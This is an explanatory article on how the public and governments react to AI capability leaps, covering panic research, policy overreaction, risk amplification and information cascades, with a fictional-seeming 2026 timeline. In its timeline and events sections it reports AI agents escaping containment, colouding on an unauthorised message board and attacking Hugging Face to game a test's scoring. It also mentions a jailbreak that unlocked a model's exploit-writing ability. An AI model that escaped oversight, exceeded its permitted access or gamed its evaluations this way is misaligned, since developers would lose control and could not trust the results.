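# Public panic, government overreach and the social response to a powerful AI system

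## What a capability leap, a panic and an overreaction are

The social response to a powerful AI system is what people, companies and governments do after the system suddenly becomes much more capable or suddenly seems dangerous. It ranges from worried talk among parents to government orders that cut off users' access to a product overnight. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary long before AI, by studying fires, bombing raids and financial crises. Several of their terms, especially "panic", have a narrower meaning in research than in conversation.

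The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of data instead of writing rule by rule, and a general-purpose one can draft a letter, repair code or plan a task. A frontier model is an ordinary product a year or two later, and developers commonly use the term "frontier model" without specifying a threshold.

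A capability leap is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large and quick enough to surprise the public or officials. Whether an advance counts as a leap therefore depends on who is judging it. In 2022, ChatGPT amazed people who had never used anything like it. Later models that reason through a problem before answering impressed casual users far less, though scientists and programmers could see the difference.

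### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes the capability really has jumped. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a "leap" in skill at finding and exploiting software flaws by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US developer released only to selected organisations in April 2026. It cites several flaws the model found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Although this is a company's account of its own product, the people who maintain the software have patched the flaws it lists, which is hard to fake. The announcement also says the jump followed a year of steady improvement, so even here the surprise was greatest for people who had not been following that progress.

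In other cases the capability has been public for some time before people notice it. The standard example is Sputnik. Most Americans had vaguely known about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and about the Soviet test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. When Sputnik went into orbit that October, they concluded that a rocket that can lift a satellite can lift a warhead, though the earlier news already supported that conclusion. Something similar happened with AI in September 2026. The filmmaker Daniel Roher had released a documentary about AI risk in March to a mixed reception; six months later friends and family were calling him to ask how bad the risks were, according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. AI's progress is easy to overlook. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call the technology underwhelming in daily use and terrifying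 in its trajectory, and someone who knows it only from daily use has little reason to pay attention to that trajectory.

The remaining possibility is an incident that reveals an existing capability few people knew about. Unlike late notice, it brings out a new fact, though the capability itself is old. The dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly about whether this had happened. The US Commerce Department invoked export controls, the rules that forbid passing a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons without a licence, apparently because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) maintains that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws, already known, and that other models on public sale could find them without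 a jailbreak. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), which rests on press reports, gives a more serious account, in which the method opened up the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic had a product to defend, and it said the government's letter contained no specifics, so an outsider could not tell in June whether officials had found a new danger or an old one.

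### Fear, flight panic and moral panic

Frightened people often behave sensibly. During the September alarm, two parents at a field hockey game asked a congressman what was going on, and the staff of one software company decided to review their risk-management systems. Even if their fears were exaggerated, it would be a mistake to call their conduct panic.

The disaster sociologist E. L. Quarantelli writes in *The Sociology of Panic* (2001) that the word "panic" mixes two ideas. The older is extreme and groundless fear, and goes back to the Greek god Pan, who could terrify people when nothing threatened them. The other is flight panic, the headlong escape or grabbing of people who have stopped considering others. They abandon even the strongest social norms, to the point where parents leave small children behind. Flight panic requires some hope of escape, so sailors in a sunken submarine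 and miners behind a rockfall do not panic in this sense, because they see no way out. Most scholars agree that flight panic is rare, brief and confined to a handful of people.

This makes flight panic an awkward fit for AI, because people have no exit to run towards when the threat is a model running in a data centre. If an AI system did cause something like flight panic, it would more likely do so indirectly, for instance through a rush on cash or fuel after a cyberattack. Even then, an orderly queue at a bank would not qualify.

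A moral panic, by contrast, is a surge of public concern about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the harm. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, draws on the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda to describe the typical case, in which part of the population demands protection from a category of people it regards as dangerous, and officials respond with punitive measures. Organisations and campaigners often stoke the fear because they gain from it. A moral panic doesn't require anyone to flee. It works through parties, churches, newspapers and other bodies with lasting members, and the participants pursue their goals rationally, even when their grounds for concern are poor.

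Aguirre counts five uses of "panic" in all. The other three are the panic attacks that psychiatrists diagnose, the mass hysteria in which physical symptoms spread through a school or an office, and a diffuse unease in whole societies about hazards that seem beyond control. In what he calls a guess, he puts panic attacks and mass hysteria at 75 to 80 per cent of the research literature, and flight panic, the stampede that most people picture when they hear the word, at 5 per cent or less.

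Fear, flight panic and moral panic also require different evidence. A researcher can find out whether people are afraid by asking them, but has to observe what people did to identify flight panic. Moral panic means concern out of proportion to the harm, so identifying it requires an estimate of the harm, and much of the harm feared from AI lies in the future. Anyone who calls concern about AI a moral panic is therefore taking a position on the risk, even if they don't state it. The commentator Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, separates fear from proportion by calling anxiety about AI rational but the ten days of talk before 18 September absurd and irresponsible.

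### Overreaction, underreaction and hindsight

Proportion also matters when governments act. In *Policy overreaction* (2012), Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out the concept because research on policy success and failure did not properly account for measures that are "too much" or "too soon". In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018), he describes an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an underreaction as one that yields less net benefit than an available alternative. He also refers to a lack of fit between *expected* costs and benefits, which is a very different test from one based on the actual results.

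A policy overreaction is a government measure whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits, given what was known when officials took it. A policy underreaction is a failure to act when the expected benefits of acting exceeded the expected costs, given what was known at the time. This standard is more useful than judging by actual costs and benefits, which would count every precaution against a danger that fails to arrive as an overreaction, including fire insurance on a house that never burns.

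Hindsight misleads because it shows only one of the many outcomes that were possible when the decision was made. A government that ignores a serious risk and gets lucky has still underreacted. A successful precaution is even harder to judge, because whether the danger was real or imaginary, nothing happens and the precaution has still burdened someone. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted them after a review. Neither the lifting of the controls nor the absence of a disaster shows whether the order was right on 12 June.

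The at-the-time standard has two difficulties. First, officials could evade it by taking care not to learn anything, so "what was known" has to include what they could have found out easily and in time. Second, people disagree about what the costs and benefits are. In an abstract for *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, Maor calls overreaction "an objective fact and, at the same time, a matter of interpretation", since perceived costs and benefits count alongside objective ones. Maor also allows for overreactions that succeed by design, and gives the example of central banker Mario Draghi's 2012 promise to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. By the standard used here, that promise was probably not an overreaction, because Draghi expected that sounding unlimited would calm the markets, and that expected benefit has to be weighed against the costs.

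### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, officials fear that a frontier model will enable an attack that would cost $100 billion. Suspending the model would prevent the attack but cost $2 billion in lost business and disrupted work. The probability of the attack without a suspension is *p*.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × $100 billion. Suspension costs $2 billion, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than 2 per cent. At *p* = 5 per cent, the expected loss from doing nothing is $5 billion, which is $3 billion more than the cost of suspension. Suspension is then the right decision, even though in 19 cases out of 20 no attack would have come, the government would have spent $2 billion to stop nothing, and critics would have the stronger argument on television.

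If suspension prevents only half the loss, perhaps because attackers can turn to another company's model, the expected benefit falls to *p* × $50 billion and the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. At 5 per cent, suspension is still worth slightly more than it costs. At 3 per cent, it produces a net loss of $0.5 billion, whereas a fully effective suspension would have produced a net gain of $1 billion.

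| Probability of the attack (*p*) | Net gain if suspension prevents all of the loss | Net gain if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$1.9 billion | −$1.95 billion |
| 2% | 0 | −$1 billion |
| 3% | +$1 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 4% | +$2 billion | 0 |
| 5% | +$3 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 10% | +$8 billion | +$3 billion |

Real officials rarely have a single figure for *p*. Suppose they know only that it lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent. That range includes the 2 per cent threshold, so whether suspension is worthwhile depends on how likely they think each part of the range is. If they treat every value as equally likely, the average is about 5 per cent and a fully effective suspension is easily worth its cost. But they might think *p* is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 per cent, which is a natural way to be unsure about a rare event. The average is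 then about 2.15 per cent, and a fully effective suspension has an expected net benefit of only $0.15 billion. If it prevents only half the loss, its cost exceeds its expected benefit by more than $0.9 billion. Two careful people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about suspension without either having panicked.

Some people distrust the average and would rather choose the option whose worst mistake is smaller. Suspending needlessly at 0.1 per cent wastes $1.9 billion in expectation, while failing to suspend at 10 per cent forgoes $8 billion. This rule favours suspension even at half effectiveness, where the figures are $1.95 billion and $3 billion. Its drawback is that a government that applied it to every new model would suspend most of them.

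Finding out more is often the best move. If belief about *p* is spread in the second way, officials would gain about $1 billion on average if they could learn the true *p* before deciding, and $0.15 billion if they could not. Learning it is therefore worth nearly $0.9 billion to them, provided that the attack does not come while they are finding out. An official who skips a two-day test in such a position has made a poor choice even if the decision turns out well.

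The kinds of surprise affect this calculation differently. A real jump in capability raises *p*, or the size of the loss, from that day on. When the public merely notices late, neither has changed, so if suspension is justified this month, it was probably justified last month too. An incident changes the estimate of the danger but not the danger itself. Suppose officials put the chance that a model will cause the loss at 1 per cent, and something then happens that is five times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, which makes *p* about 4.8 per cent and puts it above the threshold. Anthropic's point about rival models in June, if correct, mostly affects how much of the loss a suspension prevents, because suspending one model does little if equivalent models remain available.

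### The events of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations, for defensive security work.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone, in response to what Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls an unprecedented order.
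- July: AI agents that OpenAI is testing escape containment and break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- 8 September: A departing Anthropic researcher's warning in The Wall Street Journal sets off a wave of public alarm.
- 29 September: President Trump and leaders of six technology companies sign a White House accord on AI controls, voluntary and without penalties according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

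## How an AI advance turns into public alarm

Mass alarm about AI began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on the social platform X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He revealed no new capability or accident. Claude Mythos Preview had marked an advance in April, and the Hugging Face break-in had followed in July, but neither caused mass alarm. Public alarm evidently depends on more than how dangerous a technology is or how much it has just improved, and psychologists, economists and lawyers have been trying to work out what else matters since the 1970s.

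### Dread, unfamiliarity and signals

Engineers commonly measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, a hazard that kills one person every day is as bad as one that kills 3,650 people once every ten years, but most people find the second more frightening.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to be exposed to them. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported that most of these qualities reduce to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combines a sense of lost control, the possibility of catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, and bicycles scored low.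 Lay people wanted the government to regulate hazards more strictly the more they dreaded them, whereas experts' ratings of risk mostly followed the expected number of deaths.

Extinction caused by a runaway AI system would rank near the top on both dimensions. Hardly anyone has agreed to the risk, it has no precedent, and the work that might lead to it happens out of sight in a few companies. A chatbot that helps with a cover letter ranks low because the user chose it and knows roughly what it does. Alarm can therefore rise without any change in the technology if people stop thinking of AI as the chatbot and start thinking of it as the runaway system.

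An event can also frighten people because of what it suggests is coming. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls this the event's signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond their families and friends, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small mishap at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more concern if people conclude that nobody controls the hazard and that worse will follow. The paper lists several events with high signal value and the message people take from each, and two of its entries fit 2026 fairly well. People infer that the managers are not in control when chemicals turn up outside a waste site, and that the managers are hiding the risks when an official resigns on grounds of conscience.

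### How a warning grows or shrinks on its way

Signal value is part of a larger framework, the social amplification of risk, which describes how media, groups and institutions enlarge or shrink the public's response to a hazard. Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues took the idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens some parts of it, weakens others and sends on the result. In society these transmitters, or "stations", include the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, circles of friends and anyone else who passes the story on. Each station ignores most of what reaches it, interprets the rest by rules of thumb, attaches values to it and checks the result with its peers.

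Information about a risk can be filtered before it reaches journalists. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was already anxious about them. Politicians and the press then heard about the cancer risks from contaminated food and water, but not about those from the air.

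The volume of information, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries all affect how strongly a warning grows. Heavy coverage adds to alarm even when it is balanced, because repeated stories keep the hazard in people's minds and reassurance does little to calm fear. When experts argue in public about a hazard that people already fear, the audience tends to conclude that nobody understands it and to worry more.

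Amplified concern then has consequences of its own, which spread outward. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's decision to recall and burn 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25 per cent, regardless of producer. Stations can also weaken a response. When the paper appeared, the American public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without a seat belt, although the dangers of both were well documented.

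The framework relies on experts' estimates of risk as a baseline, which is a weakness for AI because estimates of its harm are disputed. Kasperson and colleagues, who originated the framework, deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, yet they set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor cause great concern. A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research body, asks whether amplification makes a risk louder or makes it larger. Kasperson and colleagues allow for both. As with the label "moral panic", without an agreed estimate of the harm, one can trace how a warning about AI grew but not say whether it grew too much.

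### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, looked more closely at why people pass a belief on. They began with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, a belief spreads because each repetition makes it seem more plausible (an informational cascade) and makes dissent riskier to a person's reputation (a reputational cascade). The two usually occur together.

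In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject learn from what others seem to believe. In Kuran and Sunstein's illustration, Ames appears to think that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but defers to Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea but accepts it because two people already believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and agrees without thinking about it. Entin decides that four friends can't all be wrong, though at best only Ames had any evidence. Nobody in the chain is being foolish, since people who can't judge the danger of a waste dump themselves do well to consult others.

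In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval or spare them trouble. Someone who doubts that a chemical dump is deadly has to explain why at length and may look heartless, so it is easier to agree. An official who thinks a spill is harmless may still hedge in case the public later decides otherwise. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump, who at first thinks her neighbours are overreacting. As other sceptics fall silent, she meets fewer people who share her doubts and begins to wonder what she has missed. Eventually she joins in the alarm, which leaves the remaining sceptics more isolated.

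Kuran and Sunstein add that a cascade stays within a subgroup if outsiders distrust its members, and that a claim's credibility depends on who makes it. If a chemical manufacturers' association calls a dump safe, listeners discount the claim and may even suspect a cover-up. AI researchers who call AI deadly gain credibility by appearing to speak against their own interest, at least with listeners who don't regard the warning as marketing.

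The same process can suppress concern about a serious danger. If voicing worry about a hazard makes people sound eccentric, they keep quiet, and others take their silence as reassurance. A cascade could have produced years of public indifference to AI risk as easily as a month of alarm.

### A worked cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled the informational half mathematically. Their model could be applied to a new AI system that is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. People decide one after another whether to raise the alarm or dismiss the danger. Each has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see earlier people's decisions but not their hints. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

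The first person has only their own hint and follows it. The second person can infer that hint from the first person's decision. If the second person's own hint agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and they flip a coin.

Suppose both raise the alarm and the third person's hint is that the system is harmless. That hint cancels the first person's, which leaves only the second person's decision, and this is weaker evidence because it may have come from the coin. After a first alarm, the second person also raises the alarm 85 per cent of the time if the system is dangerous (70 per cent plus half of the other 30) and 65 per cent of the time if it is harmless. The odds of danger are therefore 85 to 65, a probability of about 57 per cent. The third person raises the alarm despite the hint, and would also have raised it with the opposite hint, so the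 fourth person learns nothing new from that decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone afterwards.

The first two people start a correct cascade 59.5 per cent of the time. Both hints are right in 49 per cent of cases, and in another 10.5 per cent the first is right, the second is wrong and the second person chooses correctly on the coin toss. They start a wrong cascade 19.5 per cent of the time. Both hints are wrong in 9 per cent of cases, and in another 10.5 per cent the first is wrong, the second is right and the second person chooses wrongly on the coin toss. In the remaining 21 per cent, their decisions differ and cancel out, and the third person starts afresh. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or 24.7 per cent. For hints of accuracy *p*, this share is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. Almost every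 group soon starts a cascade, and the chance that ten people have not yet started one is about 0.04 per cent.

People would do much better if they could share their hints instead of watching each other's decisions. The table compares how often cascades go wrong with how often a group of eleven is wrong when its members pool their hints and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of each hint | Cascade is wrong | Majority of eleven pooled hints is wrong |
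|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36.8% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 0.03% |

In the model, an onlooker who sees two alarms in a row should put the probability of danger at about 75 per cent, and should not raise it even if a million more people join. This also makes cascades fragile, because one public piece of evidence against the alarm, no more reliable than anybody's private hint, is enough to make the next person pay attention to their own hint again.

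Lichtenberg (2026) applies cascade theory to Coxon's warning in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In this model, if hints are 70 per cent accurate, a cascade of alarm is about three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, so Lichtenberg is not quite right to conclude that a cascade can amplify a true claim exactly as readily as a false one. But all the evidence in a cascade comes from the few people who started it, so Lichtenberg is right that Coxon's enormous reach does not make his claim more credible than earlier warnings.

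Everyone in the model sees every earlier decision, but people on X see the reposts and not the users who read a post and were unconcerned, so alarm looks more unanimous than it is. The hints in the model are independent, while real people read the same newspaper article. Nobody in the model can explain their reasons, has a reputation to protect or gains from persuading others. The model also treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad, but people who think a missed danger is far worse will raise the alarm on much weaker evidence. The 24.7 per cent figure shows that sensible people who watch one another can be badly mistaken even without hysteria or manipulation, but it does not estimate how often real alarms are mistaken.

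### Two shocks without mass alarm

The reaction to Mythos in April came mainly from people with computer systems to defend. The Week's *Who’s afraid of AI?*, a digest of press commentary, describes boardroom anxiety about the model's ability to break into well-defended systems. Some 50 companies and banks had access to it through Project Glasswing, and those outside the group worried about being left behind. The digest also describes much public anger at AI, including a graduation audience in Arizona that booed former Google chief Eric Schmidt, but the grievances it lists are energy bills, jobs, and children's education and mental health.

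Axios' *Behind the Curtain* likewise describes the backlash before September as mostly about tangible costs. This suggests that Mythos made little impression on the wider public, although neither account measures how many people had heard of it. Slovic's dimensions offer a plausible reason. Software flaws are unfamiliar but inspire little dread, and the company that announced the danger also announced a programme to deal with it. The news had a much higher signal value for a bank's security chief, who knows what an attacker could do with an unknown flaw.

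The July incident was more like the accidents that risk researchers study. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR said they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the developers failed to detect the attack, and that systems from Anthropic and Meta had also recently got out of their test environments.

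This closely resembles the leaking waste site in Kasperson and colleagues' list, and people who followed AI drew the expected conclusion. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Axios, the incident had already rattled Washington when Coxon resigned. Yet most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face, and the story took several minutes to explain.

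### The September alarm

Coxon's message was easy to understand. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, and wrote that they were "gambling with our lives".

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the count later passed 170 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several views, so these figures overstate how many people read it. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, traffic to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record for that page. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It,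 Everyone Dies*, sold more books on Wednesday 9 September than he usually sells in a week. Both figures are reported without a base number, so the audience may still have been a small part of the country, but they suggest that some viewers looked for more information.

The warning passed through nearly every kind of station in the 1988 framework, and several of them changed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Television carried the warning to people who don't read X. A mental health counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats to support a different argument, that people trust AI too much and should use it less. About half the customers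 of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to medical device makers, raised anxieties about AI in calls that week. They faced much smaller risks than human extinction, such as an injection of the wrong drug. Like the buyers who avoided French cheese, they had extended a specific warning to related products.

The alarm also failed to spread in some circles. Some of the counsellor's friends agreed with her, while others thought she was "the weird friend". At an event in the San Francisco Bay Area two days after the resignation, an executive coach talked to about a dozen company chiefs and found none who took the extinction threat seriously. Kuran and Sunstein describe this local pattern, in which a belief spreads widely in one group but barely at all in another.

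The informational half of their theory fits September well, since very few people can assess the risk of extinction for themselves. The reputational half is harder to demonstrate, because an observer can't tell from a politician's public statements whether he is worried or is responding to public opinion. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and a loud advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed. He may have seen where opinion was going, or Hubinger's statement may have worried him as it worried others.

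Coxon described reputational pressure in the opposite direction. In his thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* carries in Croatian, he wrote that executives and leading researchers choose careful words in public to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If so, the public had been hearing an understated version for years, and Hubinger's post partly corrected it. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly given similar warnings to Axios for years.

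### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Better-known people had already made Coxon's argument, and Lichtenberg lists several precedents. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and later a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew about one million views in 48 hours. The employees' letter followed in July. Coxon was junior to most of these people, so seniority can't explain the difference in public response.

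His financial sacrifice didn't start the story, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios broke the news of the sacrifice on 9 September. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in Anthropic, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. The sacrifice may have helped to keep the story going, because people believe a witness who has given up money to testify.

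Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the audience had changed. When Hinton spoke, ChatGPT was five months old and most people were still marvelling at it. By September 2026, surveys showed large majorities against local data centres, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict them. People who already resented the industry had a reason to listen when one of its own employees accused it of recklessness. This explanation fits Hinton and Leike well. It fits less well for Sharma, who resigned just as opinion was turning, and barely fits the July letter, since the public can't have changed its mind about data centres that much in two months.

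The letter is the most useful comparison because it followed the same break-in and had more than a thousand signatories, some far more eminent than Coxon. It differed from his warning mainly in form. The signatories asked the government to support tools for pacing development, which sounds like a routine funding request. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone, gave a date, and left his job over it. In terms of the 1988 framework, his message was far more dramatic, and a resignation on grounds of conscience suggests that managers are hiding something. That inference went beyond what he claimed to know about safety work at Anthropic. Free Press Journal reports that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with rivals.

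More people also knew about the Hugging Face attack than at the time of the letter, because METR did not publish its findings until late August. Coxon cited the attack in his thread, so his readers could connect an abstract prediction with something that had happened. The July attack probably added more to the alarm in September than it caused on its own.

Chance probably also played a part. In the cascade model, two groups with the same evidence can settle on opposite answers because of one coin toss near the start. Something similar may happen when an algorithm shows a post to the right few thousand people in its first hour. There are only about five comparable warnings, and they differ in audience, wording, timing and luck, so nobody can say with confidence how much each factor mattered. Explanations that rely on a single cause seem to fit these cases badly.

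### Was the alarm orchestrated?

Some commentators found the suddenness suspicious. *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) reposts an Issues & Insights editorial whose writers argue that hot stories never arise by accident, so the panic "can't be organic". The writers assume their conclusion. Cascades produce sudden shifts without a planner, and the older warnings listed in the editorial show how often people have tried and failed to start this alarm.

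Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), a hostile account from a conservative site, includes facts that a reader can check. Three prominent advocates of AI regulation or safety reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of work on AI risk. He had also given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, which takes some planning. The reposts are weak evidence of a campaign, because people who work on AI risk follow one another and would have shared such a message without being asked. The scholarship shows that he had links to the field four years earlier, which is equally consistent with a campaign and with a long-standing worry about AI.

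According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the technology publication Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. The firm has worked for well-known figures in AI safety. Bret Baier had asked Coxon on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing and coming out, and Coxon had answered "Not at all". Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

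If the report is accurate, that answer was at best misleading. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement to The Wall Street Journal on 10 September that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, though the decision to leave was his own. He might have thought Baier was asking who was behind the resignation, but a viewer would have taken him to mean that he had no help at all. The email concerns the day after his post, so it shows that he had help with publicity once the story was running, but not that the firm planned the resignation or wrote the warning.

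Coxon also argued that nobody could manufacture a response on this scale, and the evidence mostly supports him. The network of AI-safety groups and funders already existed when Sharma resigned in February, and his post reached about one million views. A publicist and a newspaper exclusive may have given Coxon a better start, though it is unclear whether Sharma had similar help. But publicity alone doesn't explain why current Anthropic researchers endorsed the warning under their own names, or why so many strangers looked up the subject and bought a book about it.

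Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to set off a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They include corporations that publicise absurd damages awards as well as environmental groups that publicise chemical spills, and many of them, perhaps most, believe what they say. Their campaigns sometimes spread serious errors and sometimes draw attention to problems the public has neglected for years. Proof that professionals promoted Coxon's warning would be a good reason to distrust his account of how it spread, but it would not change the probability that AI kills everyone.

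## Whether people panic in emergencies

People who were frightened in September 2026 mostly looked things up, bought a book or raised their worries with a supplier. Disaster sociologists would have expected this. They have looked for flight panic since the 1950s, when Quarantelli published his first papers on it, and have found very few cases, even among people trying to escape burning buildings.

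### Fires, crushes and air raids

Some of the best evidence comes from the sociologist Norris Johnson's research on two American disasters of the late 1970s, a fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed about 160 people and a crush at a Cincinnati rock concert that killed 11. According to Quarantelli, Johnson found that most people in both disasters cooperated, and that strong emotion did not stop them from acting sensibly. At the concert, people at the back of the crowd kept moving forward because they could not see that others had fallen, so the deaths do not show that anyone was ruthless.

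Air raids produced little panic either. The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose researchers found little chaos in the bombed cities of Germany and Japan, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

People often flee too late. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005), a review by Anthony Mawson, reports that people under threat typically look for familiar people and places, and that being separated from people they are attached to distresses them more than physical danger does. They may stay in a burning building to find a relative, or go somewhere familiar that is no safer. An official who withholds a warning for fear of a stampede is trying to prevent something less common than people fleeing too late.

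In *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, the emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide writes that flight panic occurs when several conditions coincide: people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the way out seems to be closing fast, running looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. He adds that the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance.

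Competition for something scarce can cause a similar jam without terror. In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz had groups of people pull cones out of a bottle, each person holding a string tied to one cone. The bottle's neck let out only one cone at a time. When each person could win or lose a little money, the cones often jammed. When Mintz presented the task as a test of cooperation, they came out smoothly. The subjects were in no danger, but those playing for money had reason to think they would lose out by waiting.

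This research relies heavily on survivors' accounts, and few survivors will admit to having trampled someone. Its strict definition of panic also keeps the count low, since it excludes people who run from a fire carrying their children. But if ruthless competition had been common in the Kentucky nightclub, many survivors would have seen others doing it.

### The Martian invasion of 1938

The most famous mass panic in American history was probably much smaller than people remember. On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, a play that presented a Martian invasion of New Jersey partly as news bulletins. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country.

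The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic backing in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). Time's *Radio* gives his team's estimates that 6 million people heard the broadcast, 1.7 million believed it was news and 1.2 million were frightened. On these figures, 28 per cent of the audience believed it. Quarantelli, who also takes Cantril's data at face value, says that only 12 per cent believed it even remotely. The two shares are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to treat both with caution.

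In Slate (2013), the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow disputed the larger claims. On the night of the broadcast, the ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2 per cent named the Welles play or something like it, and none said "a news broadcast". Most listeners preferred a popular ventriloquist on another network, and several CBS stations, including Boston's, did not carry the play. Cantril relied heavily on a poll taken six weeks later, after the sensational press coverage. That poll put the audience at more than double any other measure. He defended it because it reached small towns and homes without telephones, but he admitted that the publicity might have affected the answers.

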